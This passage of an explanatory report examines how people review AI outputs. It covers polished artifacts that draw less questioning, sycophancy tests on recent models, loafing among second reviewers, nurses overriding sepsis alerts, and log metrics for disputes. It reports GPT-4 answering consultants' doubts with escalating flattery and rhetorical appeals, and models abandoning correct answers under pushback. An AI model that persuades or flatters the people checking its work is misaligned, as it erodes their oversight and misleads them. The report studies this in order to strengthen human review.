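| Refining the work over several rounds | +9.7 points |
| Questioning the model's reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Noticing missing context | −5.2 points |

The last three differences are small in percentage points but larger in relative terms, because these behaviours are uncommon. Users who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not, and Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* puts the gap between the two groups at 14.7 points. These figures imply that users questioned the reasoning in roughly 16% of all conversations, so a drop of 3.1 points means about a fifth less questioning. The same calculation for missing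 context gives a drop of about a quarter.

Conversations with more refinement usually also have more questioning, and conversations with artifacts had more refinement. Based on that alone, one would expect them to have about 1.4 points more questioning, but they had 3.1 points less.

Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Users may treat work that looks finished as finished. The tasks may be ones where facts matter less than looks or function, such as designing a user interface. Or users may evaluate the output outside the chat, by running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague.

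Checks outside the chat would most change how to interpret the result. A programmer who runs the code may learn more about it than one who asks Claude to explain it, but the classifiers would record only the request for an explanation. The drop in noticing missing context may also have occurred because users who clarify their goals and provide examples at the start leave less context out.

The discussion guide calls the pattern "the artifact effect", though Anthropic stresses that its findings are correlational. Researchers could test whether polish itself is the cause by giving people the same content as plain text and as a formatted document. The sample consists of Claude.ai users in general, probably including many early adopters. The data cover only one week, so they can't show whether people question less over time.

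### When the AI argues back

A reviewer who questions an output may get a reply that argues for it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Kate Kellogg of the MIT Sloan School of Management and colleagues. In the study, 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. They wrote 4,339 prompts, about 60 each, and often asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions. The researchers categorised the persuasive tactics in its replies.

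GPT-4's replies escalated in three steps. It first added statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. If a consultant pushed further, it apologised, flattered and promised effort and transparency, but kept the conclusion. After more questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. Some replies told consultants "You are correct in your assessment", while others apologised for the confusion but pointed out that they had not provided any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model produced a lot of data and analyses that nobody had requested.

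Replies like these make checking take longer. Suppose the reviewer asks why the floor damage counts as old and receives four paragraphs on depreciation rates, typical lifespans and similar claims. She now has a dozen statements to verify instead of one. If she has only four minutes, she will probably either accept the recommendation or ignore the reply.

Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, concludes that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". That is a lot to infer from one task and one 2023 model. Categorising GPT-4's replies shows what the consultants read, but not how many of them accepted a wrong answer because of it. Measuring that would require a comparison group that received neutral replies. Accounts of the study also differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants, perhaps because that figure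 includes people who did not try to validate anything.

### When the AI gives way

Other research has found the opposite problem, that models give in too easily. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which asking ten models "are you sure?" made them change 46% of their answers on average.

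Separating the tone of a reply from its content makes the two findings easier to reconcile. GPT-4 apologised to the consultants but kept its recommendation. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found a similar mismatch in OLMo-2 7B, a small open model. When Lee challenged its answers to exam questions, the model opened 80% of its full-length replies with a concession but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. The consultants were also questioning a long business analysis, while most tests of sycophancy use short answers.

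Gupta and colleagues found that three small open models adopted the user's answer more often when a challenge proposed that answer than when it only said the model was wrong. The increase was 14 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. A reviewer who writes "Shouldn't this be €3,100?" is therefore more likely to get agreement than one who asks whether the amount is right, whether or not €3,100 is correct.

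*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined 81 factual errors that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had already repeated once. Asking again fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. But supplying a plausible wrong answer turned many right answers into wrong ones, so the model seems to have followed whatever answer the user gave it.

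Lee got more encouraging results with the bare challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen3-4B, another small model, answered multiple-choice exam questions and then replied to the challenge. With replies of up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and accuracy did not improve.

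Tran and Lee probably disagree because they used different tasks. A model can work through four options again if it has the space, but reconsidering won't give it a fact it never learned. In an insurance claim, the system can recalculate a deduction, but it can't work out what the plumber said on the phone.

### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 trials. Each trial replayed a question and the model's answer, followed by one line of pushback. For comparison, Huang and Zhang repeated the exchange without that line. The table shows how much the pushback raised the share of changed answers to moral questions.

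| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers, whether the user gave an opposing opinion or merely disputed the answer. Across the models, how easily a model gave way to an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to how easily it gave way to a mere dispute. An operator who has learned how one model responds to a challenge can't assume the next will respond the same way.

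The moral questions have no agreed right answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell corrections from mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies when the user didn't push back, and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with calculations ended on the correct side. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In one trial it said it was recalculating, but showed no calculation and gave a new wrong value.

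Written calculations don't guarantee that a model will correct a wrong answer either. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a derivation with a planted error, the model in some conditions held on to the wrong answer more firmly than when it saw only the answer.

Nine of the eleven models ran with little or no reasoning before they answered, so these models may behave differently when operators leave reasoning on. The tests counted changed answers but did not examine how strongly a model defended the answers it kept. They don't show whether newer models still respond to professionals the way GPT-4 did.

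### What the operator learns from the reply

A reply to "are you sure?" is informative only if the model changes wrong answers more often than right ones. Let e be the error rate, w the share of wrong answers that the model changes when challenged, and r the share of right answers that it changes. If the model changes its answer, the chance that the original was wrong is

e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × r).

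If the AI keeps its answer, the same formula applies with 1 − w in place of w and 1 − r in place of r. The table uses the insurance system's error rate of 5%. The last two rows use the rates that Lee measured for Qwen3-4B with long replies.

| Model's response to a challenge | w | r | Chance the original was wrong if the model changes it | Chance it was wrong if the model keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
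| Always keeps its answer | 0% | 0% | – | 5% |
| Always gives way | 100% | 100% | 5% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, exam questions | 43.2% | 13.6% | 14% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B, school science questions | 49.6% | 3.6% | 42% | 3% |

The first two models' replies are useless to the reviewer because the chance of an error is 5% both before and after she asks. Qwen3-4B's replies are more informative, but even on the science questions, an answer it withdrew was more likely to be right than wrong. Lee did not count changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would make the replies slightly more informative than they appear in the table.

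Challenging every output can therefore lower accuracy. Lee points out that it raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy was below w / (w + r), which is 76% for the exam questions and 93% for the science questions. If the insurance system responded to challenges as Qwen3-4B did and the reviewer accepted every revised answer, its accuracy would fall from 95% to about 84% with the rates from the exam questions, or about 94% with those from the science questions.

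Asking the model how confident it is may not help. In Tran's tests, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy stayed the same.

The reviewer may not realise how little she has learned from the AI's reply. She may think she checked the recommendation because the AI defended it fluently, or that she caught an error because it quickly apologised. If the system then pays €3,100 because she suggested that amount, the usage log records a challenge followed by a correction, even if the original amount was right.

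## How colleagues, rank and accountability affect who objects

A reviewer who still has doubts after the AI replies can ask a colleague. Many organisations also require a second person to approve important decisions. Colleagues can catch errors the reviewer misses, but they can also give her reasons to check less or to keep an objection to herself.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of wrong recommendations, and one missing an error doesn't make the other more likely to miss it. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% and catch 84%. If each checks less carefully because the other is also checking, and catches only 40%, they miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and catch 64%, only slightly more than one careful reviewer would catch alone.

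The gain also shrinks if both reviewers find the same errors difficult. Suppose each catches 90% of the easy half of the errors and 30% of the hard half, still 60% overall. Together they catch 99% of the easy errors and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall.

The table applies these rates to the insurer's 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An error costs €500, and having a second person check every claim costs €4,000.

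| Reviewers | Errors caught | Value of the extra errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 30 | – |
| Two, working independently | 42 | €6,000 |
| Two who find the same errors difficult | 37.5 | €3,750 |
| Two who both relax | 32 | €1,000 |

The second check saves more than it costs only when the two reviewers work independently. Relaxed reviewers may work faster, which would lower that cost. Two reviewers also raise more false disputes than one. If either can reject a recommendation and each independently disputes 4% of the correct ones, together they dispute 7.8% of the correct ones.

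In many offices, the second reviewer sees only what the first one accepted. Of the 932 claims the first reviewer accepts, 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 2%. The second reviewer is more likely to miss the remaining errors because they are rarer and probably harder to spot.

### Less effort when someone else is checking

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, looked for it in a simulated chemical plant control room. Thirty-six people did mental arithmetic, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated process. They could verify each of the automation's 144 decisions by opening two readings. Half believed that a partner behind a partition was monitoring the same process, and that a check by either would count for both.

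People who worked alone fully checked 112 of the 144 decisions on average, while those who believed they had a partner checked 85. In pairs, at least one partner checked 125 of the decisions. Two people checking independently at the same rate as those working alone would have covered about 137. People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less.

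The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can fully cancel the gain from a second person. That conclusion is strong for an experiment with 36 people, which may have been too small to detect a slight advantage for pairs.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and together a team performed no better than one person. People who shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as those working alone, and their teams performed better than one person.

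Two reviewers who each catch a quarter fewer errors than they would alone can still catch more together than one working alone, depending on how good they are. If two independent reviewers would each catch 60% of errors alone, they would drop to 45% each but still catch about 70% together. The loss cancels the whole gain from adding a second reviewer only if each would catch about 89% alone. The laboratory tasks are relatively easy to check completely, so their results may understate how useful a second reviewer is for difficult claims.

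Adding people can make a group less reliable. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a 2004 argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. If each added reviewer at the insurer lowered everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points, two reviewers would together catch 70% of errors, three would catch 66% and four would catch 48%.

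### Reliance on the previous check

Loafing also occurs when people check the same work one after the other. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, participants checked the quality of chemical products after a partner whose work was almost free of errors. Over time they checked less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. The partner's good record reduced checking just as a reliable system's does. A manager who countersigns a good reviewer's work may therefore stop reading it, as a reviewer may with a reliable AI's output.

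*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) replaced the human partner with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly marked the defects. The marks were complete for the first 240 images, but in the last 80, five defects had no mark. On average, students who worked with the robot found 3.3 of these five, and those who worked alone found 4.2.

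Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image, searched for about the same time, and gave similar ratings of their own effort and responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked without seeing, as some participants did in the earlier Berlin experiments. The evidence is thin, because the reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided result would probably not have been significant at the usual 5% level.

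It is also unclear whether loafing was the cause. By the time of the first miss, the students had seen 72 correctly marked defects, so trust learned from those marks could explain the result. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a third group that sees the same marks but is told nothing about a team. In an earlier experiment, where people filled gift bags with cotton balls, working with a robot partner did not lower performance.

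The students with the robot still produced better results overall. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the defects the students found would bring the total to about 94 if they left the robot's correct marks in place. People working alone found about 77, or 80%.

### Two-person crews

Aircraft have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment on whether a second person also protects against an automated aid's mistakes. Forty-eight students flew simulated flights alone, and 96 flew them in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, while the other instruments were always right.

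On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference to either number. If one person misses 1.85 events, two people monitoring independently would be expected to miss only about 0.6. But the co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems. Only the pilot could press the response buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed an error had to tell the pilot. The error counts don't show whether co-pilots failed to notice errors or noticed them and kept quiet.

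Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) also varied the training they gave students. Students who learned about automation bias and its two kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. Neither telling students they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one significantly reduced errors. None of the training reduced the number of events students missed.

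The evidence on professional crews is weaker. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a 2001 study of aircrews by Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues as finding no obvious benefit from teamwork. But Skitka notes that the NASA pilot simulation run alongside her student experiment tested only two-person crews, with no comparable group of pilots flying alone. Such a study can show that crews make automation errors, but not whether they make fewer than single pilots would.

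### Accountability and blame

People may check more carefully when they expect to answer for their own checking, as Cymek's participants did when they expected individual feedback. In another student experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found less automation bias among people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. So it seems to matter what an operator has to answer for, and a reviewer who must account for her speed has little reason to check more.

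Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in 1998 that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but they may simply have been more conscientious. Airline pilots are already responsible for their passengers and can lose their licence, so an experimenter can't add much accountability.

An organisation can hold people accountable for how they decide or for how their decisions turn out. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than 1,000 participants, accountability for outcomes improved accuracy more, while accountability for process led people to share knowledge more effectively. Unlike forecasters, insurance reviewers often don't find out whether they were right.

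Accountability can also discourage objections if the organisation blames some mistakes more than others. Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, A the blame she expects for accepting a wrong output, and O the blame for overriding a correct one. To keep her expected blame as low as possible, she should override only if

q > O / (A + O).

If a reviewer would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding an output and wrongly accepting one, she overrides when she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override would bring nine times as much blame, she overrides only when she is more than 90% sure the output is wrong. She would then accept the recommendation even if she were 80% sure that the floor damage was fresh and the recommendation therefore wrong.

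*Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, recounts a case that Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, described to the Wall Street Journal in 2023. An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, but she was sure the algorithm had not taken his leukaemia into account. She said she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew his blood, and the test came back negative.

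The hospital disputes that account of its rules. It says the protocol is recommended but not required, and that nurses face discipline for an override only if it blatantly violates standards of care. But people act on the rules they believe are in force, so an assurance they have never heard won't change what they do.

Following an AI's advice may also shift some blame away from an operator. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged decision-makers who had received advice. When the decision-makers followed it, responsibility shifted slightly less to an AI adviser than to a human one, with a difference of only 2 to 3 points on scores of around 36. When they defied the advice, its source made no difference. The decisions were about selfish and generous behaviour, and a hospital or insurer may assign blame differently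 for professional errors.

### When an output becomes an order

A worker's rank determines whether they can act on an objection alone. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how a sepsis alert prompted a charge nurse, who was directing the work, to tell Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, to give an elderly patient intravenous fluids. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluids could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway, and he refused. A physician who overheard them stepped in and ordered a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

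By the time Hart objected, a superior had told Hart to act on the alert, so disputing the output meant disobeying a colleague. The physician had the authority to change the treatment and so could settle the disagreement in moments. If no physician had been within earshot, the outcome would have depended on how long Hart was willing to refuse. This is Hart's account, and the hospital declined to comment on the case.

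A rule that requires a superior's consent to override an AI output reduces the share of AI errors that staff stop. If a nurse objects to 60% of wrong alerts and the physician agrees with 60% of those objections, they override only 36% of the wrong alerts. The rule also prevents some mistaken overrides, which may justify it where such mistakes are dangerous.

In a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of these nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% said they were not allowed to override it. The union campaigns on the issue, and what nurses believed about their authority may differ from hospital policy. The survey did not count how often they objected.

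Management can discourage questions without forbidding them. Before UC Davis introduced a wearable monitor called BioButton, Beebe, who is also a union representative, asked the hospital's leadership for a formal discussion. She told Scientific American that she and other nurses came across as resistant to technology when they raised questions. After piloting the device for about a year, the hospital decided against it because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

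### Targets that colleagues share

A team target can turn an objection into extra work for colleagues. If the reviewer's team shares a queue, the time she spends on overrides leaves more claims for the others. Escalating a claim also takes a senior colleague's time. The queue grows further if the employer requires staff to use AI and they produce more work than their colleagues can review.

Targets can also undermine a second check. If the insurer requires two reviews per claim but hires no more reviewers, each reviewer has two minutes per check instead of four. Each may then catch 40% of errors instead of 60%, even if both work as hard as before.

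### Silence from fear and from futility

Organisational psychologists use "voice" to mean expressing concerns or suggestions at work to change something, and "silence" to mean withholding information that could help. *Voice in the Void* (Andrieu, Milhabet and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several motives for silence. Defensive silence comes from fear of the consequences, and acquiescent silence from the belief that speaking up is futile. People also stay silent to protect their colleagues. For example, a second reviewer might not object to an AI output if doing so would expose a colleague's mistake in approving it.

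Employees may stay silent more often because speaking up seems futile than because they are afraid. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes a 2009 US survey in which 26% of respondents had withheld problems or ideas because speaking up seemed futile, and 20% because they feared personal consequences. In a large multinational company, futility was 1.8 times as common a reason as fear for withholding ideas from a direct supervisor.

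Andrieu and colleagues tested whether people learn this kind of silence. In the first of two experiments, 339 students made suggestions on four aspects of university life. After each topic, one group read that the experimenters had kept their suggestions, and another read that the experimenters had not kept them. A third group went straight to the next topic. Across both experiments, which had 654 participants, people whose suggestions repeatedly had no effect were less likely to use new opportunities to speak up and felt increasingly helpless. The students risked nothing by making suggestions, so fear of reprisal is an unlikely explanation.

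The insurance reviewer could learn the same lesson. Suppose a report about the faulty floor rule takes her 20 minutes, which costs €20, and a correction would be worth €100. If she knows nothing about how the insurer handles reports, she might put the chance of a correction at 1/2, which makes the first report worth €50. She lowers that chance to 1/(n + 2) after n reports without a result, the same formula as for the AI's errors. After four, the chance is 1/6 and the next report is worth about €17, less than it costs, so she stops. If the insurer then appoints someone to deal with reports, she is unlikely to notice, because she no longer sends any.

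Unlike a report, an override takes effect immediately. A claims reviewer can keep correcting the amounts on her own claims long after she has given up on getting the rule behind them changed. When people come to believe that objecting is futile, reports and escalations should therefore fall before overrides do, although no one seems to have tested this.

Research on employee silence is mostly about suggestions and complaints to managers, and it is unclear how far this research applies to objections to AI. In one observational study, 180 intensive-care physicians and nurses worked with an AI in a simulated unit. Teams that drew more information from the AI also spoke up more, but only among the higher-performing teams. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) describes a randomised study that compared AI with human-led surveys as a way to collect concerns from about 2,000 consultants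 at a global firm. The study did not examine whether the consultants objected to AI outputs in their work.

The most important gap in the evidence on teams that use deployed AI systems is that no published field study appears to record who noticed a wrong output, who said so, how the others responded, and whether the same person objected the next time. The nurses' accounts show that rank and fear of blame can discourage people from objecting to AI outputs, but not how often this happens.

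### Challenge procedures in aviation

Airlines had a similar problem with colleagues staying silent. In a simulator study in the 1970s, captains pretended to lose consciousness during a landing, and nearly one in four first officers failed to take over. Around 1980, after several accidents in which the crew was at fault, the industry developed crew resource management, which Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe as training crews to use all available resources, including their teammates' opinions. The training later expanded to cabin crew and ground staff, and other industries adopted it, most notably medicine. Teamwork is now a standard part of pilot training, and the Australian regulator, CASA, devotes a volume of its course material to it, *Resource booklet 5 Teamwork* (2021).

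One widely taught procedure, abbreviated as PACE, has four increasingly firm steps. The first officer begins with a probe, such as asking what speed the captain is aiming for. If that doesn't help, she alerts the captain that the aircraft is too slow. She then challenges the captain directly and calls for a specific action, such as breaking off the landing. In an emergency, she takes control. Some airlines also use a two-challenge rule, under which a pilot takes over if the other fails to respond to two challenges in a row.

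These procedures make it easier to speak up. A first officer who challenges the captain is doing what both learned in training, so the captain has less reason to take it as an insult. She also already knows what she is allowed to do if the captain doesn't answer. Hart had no agreed next step when the charge nurse repeated the order.

Despite training, research still lists missing or ineffective intervention among the causes of safety-related events in airline operations, along with risky decisions and the pursuit of efficiency. A challenge procedure also works only if somebody notices the error, so it can't help if both pilots rely on the same faulty display. Two insurance reviewers who disagree about whether a floor looks old also lack the kind of agreed limits that pilots have for speed and height.

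## What to record and compute from usage logs

An insurer can tell from its usage log whether reviewers object less often than they used to, if the log records more than clicks and times. To tell whether reviewers trust the system for good reason or have stopped paying attention, the insurer also needs evidence from outside the log, such as the true error rate.

### The fields a log needs

The table lists ten fields, with the burst pipe claim as an example.

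| Field | Example | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown | Pay €2,400, refuse €700 for the floor | Later edits may overwrite it |
| Version | Model 1, prompt 14 | An update can change the error rate |
| Stakes | A claim of €3,100 | Checking small claims less can be sensible |
| Operator | Reviewer A | To follow the same person over time |
| Tenure | Her 41st output | To compare newcomers with veterans |
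| Time displayed | 14:02:10 to 14:06:10 | To calculate decision time |
| Evidence opened | Photographs, invoice | It is the clearest trace of a check |
| Action | Override, pay €3,100 | To count disputes |
| Reason | Floor damage is fresh | To find faulty rules |
| Final outcome | Plumber confirms the damage is new | To establish who was right |

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) points out that a one-click approval records that a person approved a decision but not what they checked. It illustrates a fuller record with an invented warranty claim. An AI blames a fault in a ventilation unit on a sensor, partly because of the title of a service bulletin. The reviewer rejects the argument based on the bulletin, because the bulletin covers serial numbers 1000 to 1999 and the unit's number is 2407. She adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor did not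 help. The record keeps the rejected argument, her reasons and the version of each document she saw, so an auditor can reconstruct her decision even if the manufacturer later revises the bulletin.

The action field should distinguish a reviewer who declines to decide from one who lets a claim time out. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) make declining a separate action in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard for recording work that people share with AI agents. They also warn against treating overrides as proof that the AI was wrong, since reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed. The log therefore needs a separate field for the outcome.

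An analyst who reads only part of a log can miscount disputes. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* documents the records of its coding agent, Claude Code. One type of entry records the results of actions, and because a rejected action never runs, every entry of this type is marked "accept". Rejections appear only in another type of entry, which records decisions. An analyst who calculated the dispute rate from the results would get zero.

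### A sample from the claims team

In the sample below, reviewer A is new and reviewer B has seen more than 6,000 outputs. The insurer updated the system after claim 5. A standing rule approved claims 4 and 7 without showing them to anyone.

| Claim | AI's proposal | Version | Reviewer and output number | Seconds displayed | Files opened | Action | Reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
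| 1 | €2,400 of €3,100 | 1 | A, 41 | 240 | 2 | Override | Damage is fresh | AI wrong |
| 2 | €180 of €180 | 1 | B, 6,201 | 9 | 0 | Accept | – | Unknown |
| 3 | €950 of €950 | 1 | A, 42 | 150 | 1 | Accept | – | Unknown |
| 4 | €40 of €40 | 1 | Standing rule | – | – | Accept | – | Unknown |
| 5 | €900 of €1,200 | 1 | B, 6,202 | 35 | 0 | Accept | – | AI wrong |
| 6 | €620 of €620 | 2 | A, 43 | 200 | 2 | Query, accept | – | Unknown |
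| 7 | €35 of €35 | 2 | Standing rule | – | – | Accept | – | Unknown |
| 8 | €2,000 of €2,000 | 2 | B, 6,203 | 60 | 1 | Override | Duplicate invoice | AI right |
| 9 | €410 of €410 | 2 | B, 6,204 | 12 | 0 | Accept | – | Unknown |
| 10 | €500 of €750 | 2 | A, 44 | 1,860 | 1 | Accept | – | Unknown |
| 11 | €1,600 of €1,600 | 2 | A, 45 | 90 | 1 | Interrupt | Wrong bank account | AI wrong |
| 12 | €300 of €300 | 2 | B, 6,205 | 8 | 0 | Accept | – | Unknown |

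These rows provide the data for seven measures. Each can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how carefully people review AI outputs.

| Measure | Formula | In the sample | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute rate | disputed outputs / outputs shown | 3/10 = 30% | It depends on which outputs reviewers see |
| Query rate | outputs with a query / outputs shown | 1/10 = 10% | People may ask and then accept a wrong answer |
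| Evidence-opening rate | outputs with a file opened / outputs shown | 6/10 = 60% | People may open a file without taking it in |
| Decision time | time of decision − time displayed | Median of 75 seconds | It includes breaks |
| Edit distance | words inserted, deleted or replaced / words in the longer text | 3/150 = 2% for claim 1's letter | Small edits can matter more than large ones |
| Interruption rate | outputs stopped midway / outputs shown | 1/10 = 10% | Short tasks leave no time to interrupt |
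| Automatic approval share | outputs approved by a standing rule / all outputs | 2/12 = 17% | One decision can produce hundreds of approvals |

Ten decisions are too few to draw conclusions from. If people dispute 3 of 10, the true dispute rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

A catch rate calculated from the outcome column can be too high, because people investigate disputed outputs more often than accepted ones. Reviewers disputed two of the three outputs that turned out to be wrong, which gives a catch rate of 67%. But nobody knows whether the AI was right in six of the claims the reviewers accepted. If two of those were also wrong, the catch rate would be 40%.

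### What can distort the measures

The dispute rate changes when the insurer changes which outputs it shows to reviewers. An example policy in CHAP sends routine outputs to full review if the AI's confidence is below 70%, spot-checks those between 70% and 85%, and skips or samples the rest. An insurer that adopted this policy would probably see its dispute rate jump, because reviewers would mostly see doubtful outputs. The log should also record why each output went to a reviewer.

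*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the override rate with the system's measured error rate, on the principle that an operator who never overrides a machine that makes errors is not reviewing its outputs. This inference is reliable only over many outputs. If 5% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors without disputing any correct outputs, the chance that they dispute nothing is 22% over 50 outputs and still about 5% over 100.

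Agreement with the AI also doesn't show how its advice influenced the operator, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes. On claim 3, A may have arrived at €950 herself, or she may have abandoned her own estimate of €700. These cases look the same in the log unless she enters an amount before seeing the AI's.

More queries don't necessarily mean that people catch more errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling, copying and typing of 77 people who worked with a chatbot. They had inserted plausible misinformation into the chatbot's answers. In one pattern they linked to high overreliance, people hesitated, asked follow-up questions and still accepted the misinformation.

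*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether operators ask for more information when the stakes rise. It argues that a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. This inference is too strong for a reviewer who opens the photographs instead of asking the AI about them.

Whether a reviewer opened the evidence can be a good measure of checking if the analyst knows which evidence matters. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), all 20 lookups of a line that exposed a wrong figure led to a correction, and all 16 errors that got through came from reviews without such a lookup. In the Berlin experiments, however, some students opened every necessary reading and still missed the contradiction. An insurer could at least count only the files that bear on the recommendation, so that opening the policy doesn't count as checking the floor.

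Decision time is sensitive to breaks. A had claim 10 on screen for 31 minutes, perhaps because she went to lunch. That one claim raises the average from 89 to 266 seconds but the median only from 60 to 75. Analysts often remove idle time, but they define it differently. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of logs from almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, excludes idle periods of more than two minutes. Liu and colleagues count three seconds without activity as idle. With a limit that short, time spent studying a photograph counts as idle. Removing it could hide careful work, since the programmers who caught the hidden defects in Dissanayake's experiment spent most of their time without typing.

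Analysts can also record how people spend their time when working with AI. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes the CUPS scheme, which divides a programmer's time with an AI assistant into 12 states, such as writing a prompt or editing a recent suggestion. For an insurer, it may be enough to group claims by difficulty and compare review times. If reviewers spend no longer on complicated claims than on simple ones, they may not be reading the complicated ones.

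Edit distance measures only how much of the text changed. In the letter for claim 1, A changed three words and raised the payment by €700. Rewriting a stiff 30-word opening paragraph would give an edit distance of 20% without changing anything of substance. The log should therefore mark whether an edit changed the decision.

The choice of denominator also affects measures of editing. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of all the code agents wrote ended up in programmers' saved work, or 65.4% excluding code that the agents themselves rewrote.

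The interruption rate depends on how long each AI turn lasts. A typical turn of Claude Code in SWE-chat lasted about 20 seconds, which gives users little chance to stop it. If the insurer's system runs longer tasks, interruptions may rise even if reviewers aren't watching more closely.

Standing rules can make operators look more agreeable than they are. If B clicks "Always approve claims under €50" once, the log may show 400 acceptances over the next month, although B made only one decision. Claude Code's records avoid this with a field for the source of each decision. The field separates configuration settings, automatic scripts and permanent permissions from temporary permissions and from refusals by the user.

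### Labelling challenges written in free text

A reviewer who types "That can't be right, the damage is fresh" has challenged the output without clicking "Override". Labeling thousands of such messages by hand takes too long, so researchers have a language model do it.

Baumann and colleagues gave a model each message and the whole conversation before it. The model labelled the message as a correction, a rejection, a report that something doesn't work, or no pushback, and gave a reason in one or two sentences. To validate the labels, two people first refined the written definitions until they agreed on 10 messages. They then labelled 90 more independently and agreed on 80. They agreed on 85 when they only had to decide whether a message was pushback.

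Two people who guess will also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the yes-or-no decision, observed agreement was 94.4% and chance agreement was about 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.89. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With all four labels, kappa was 0.83.

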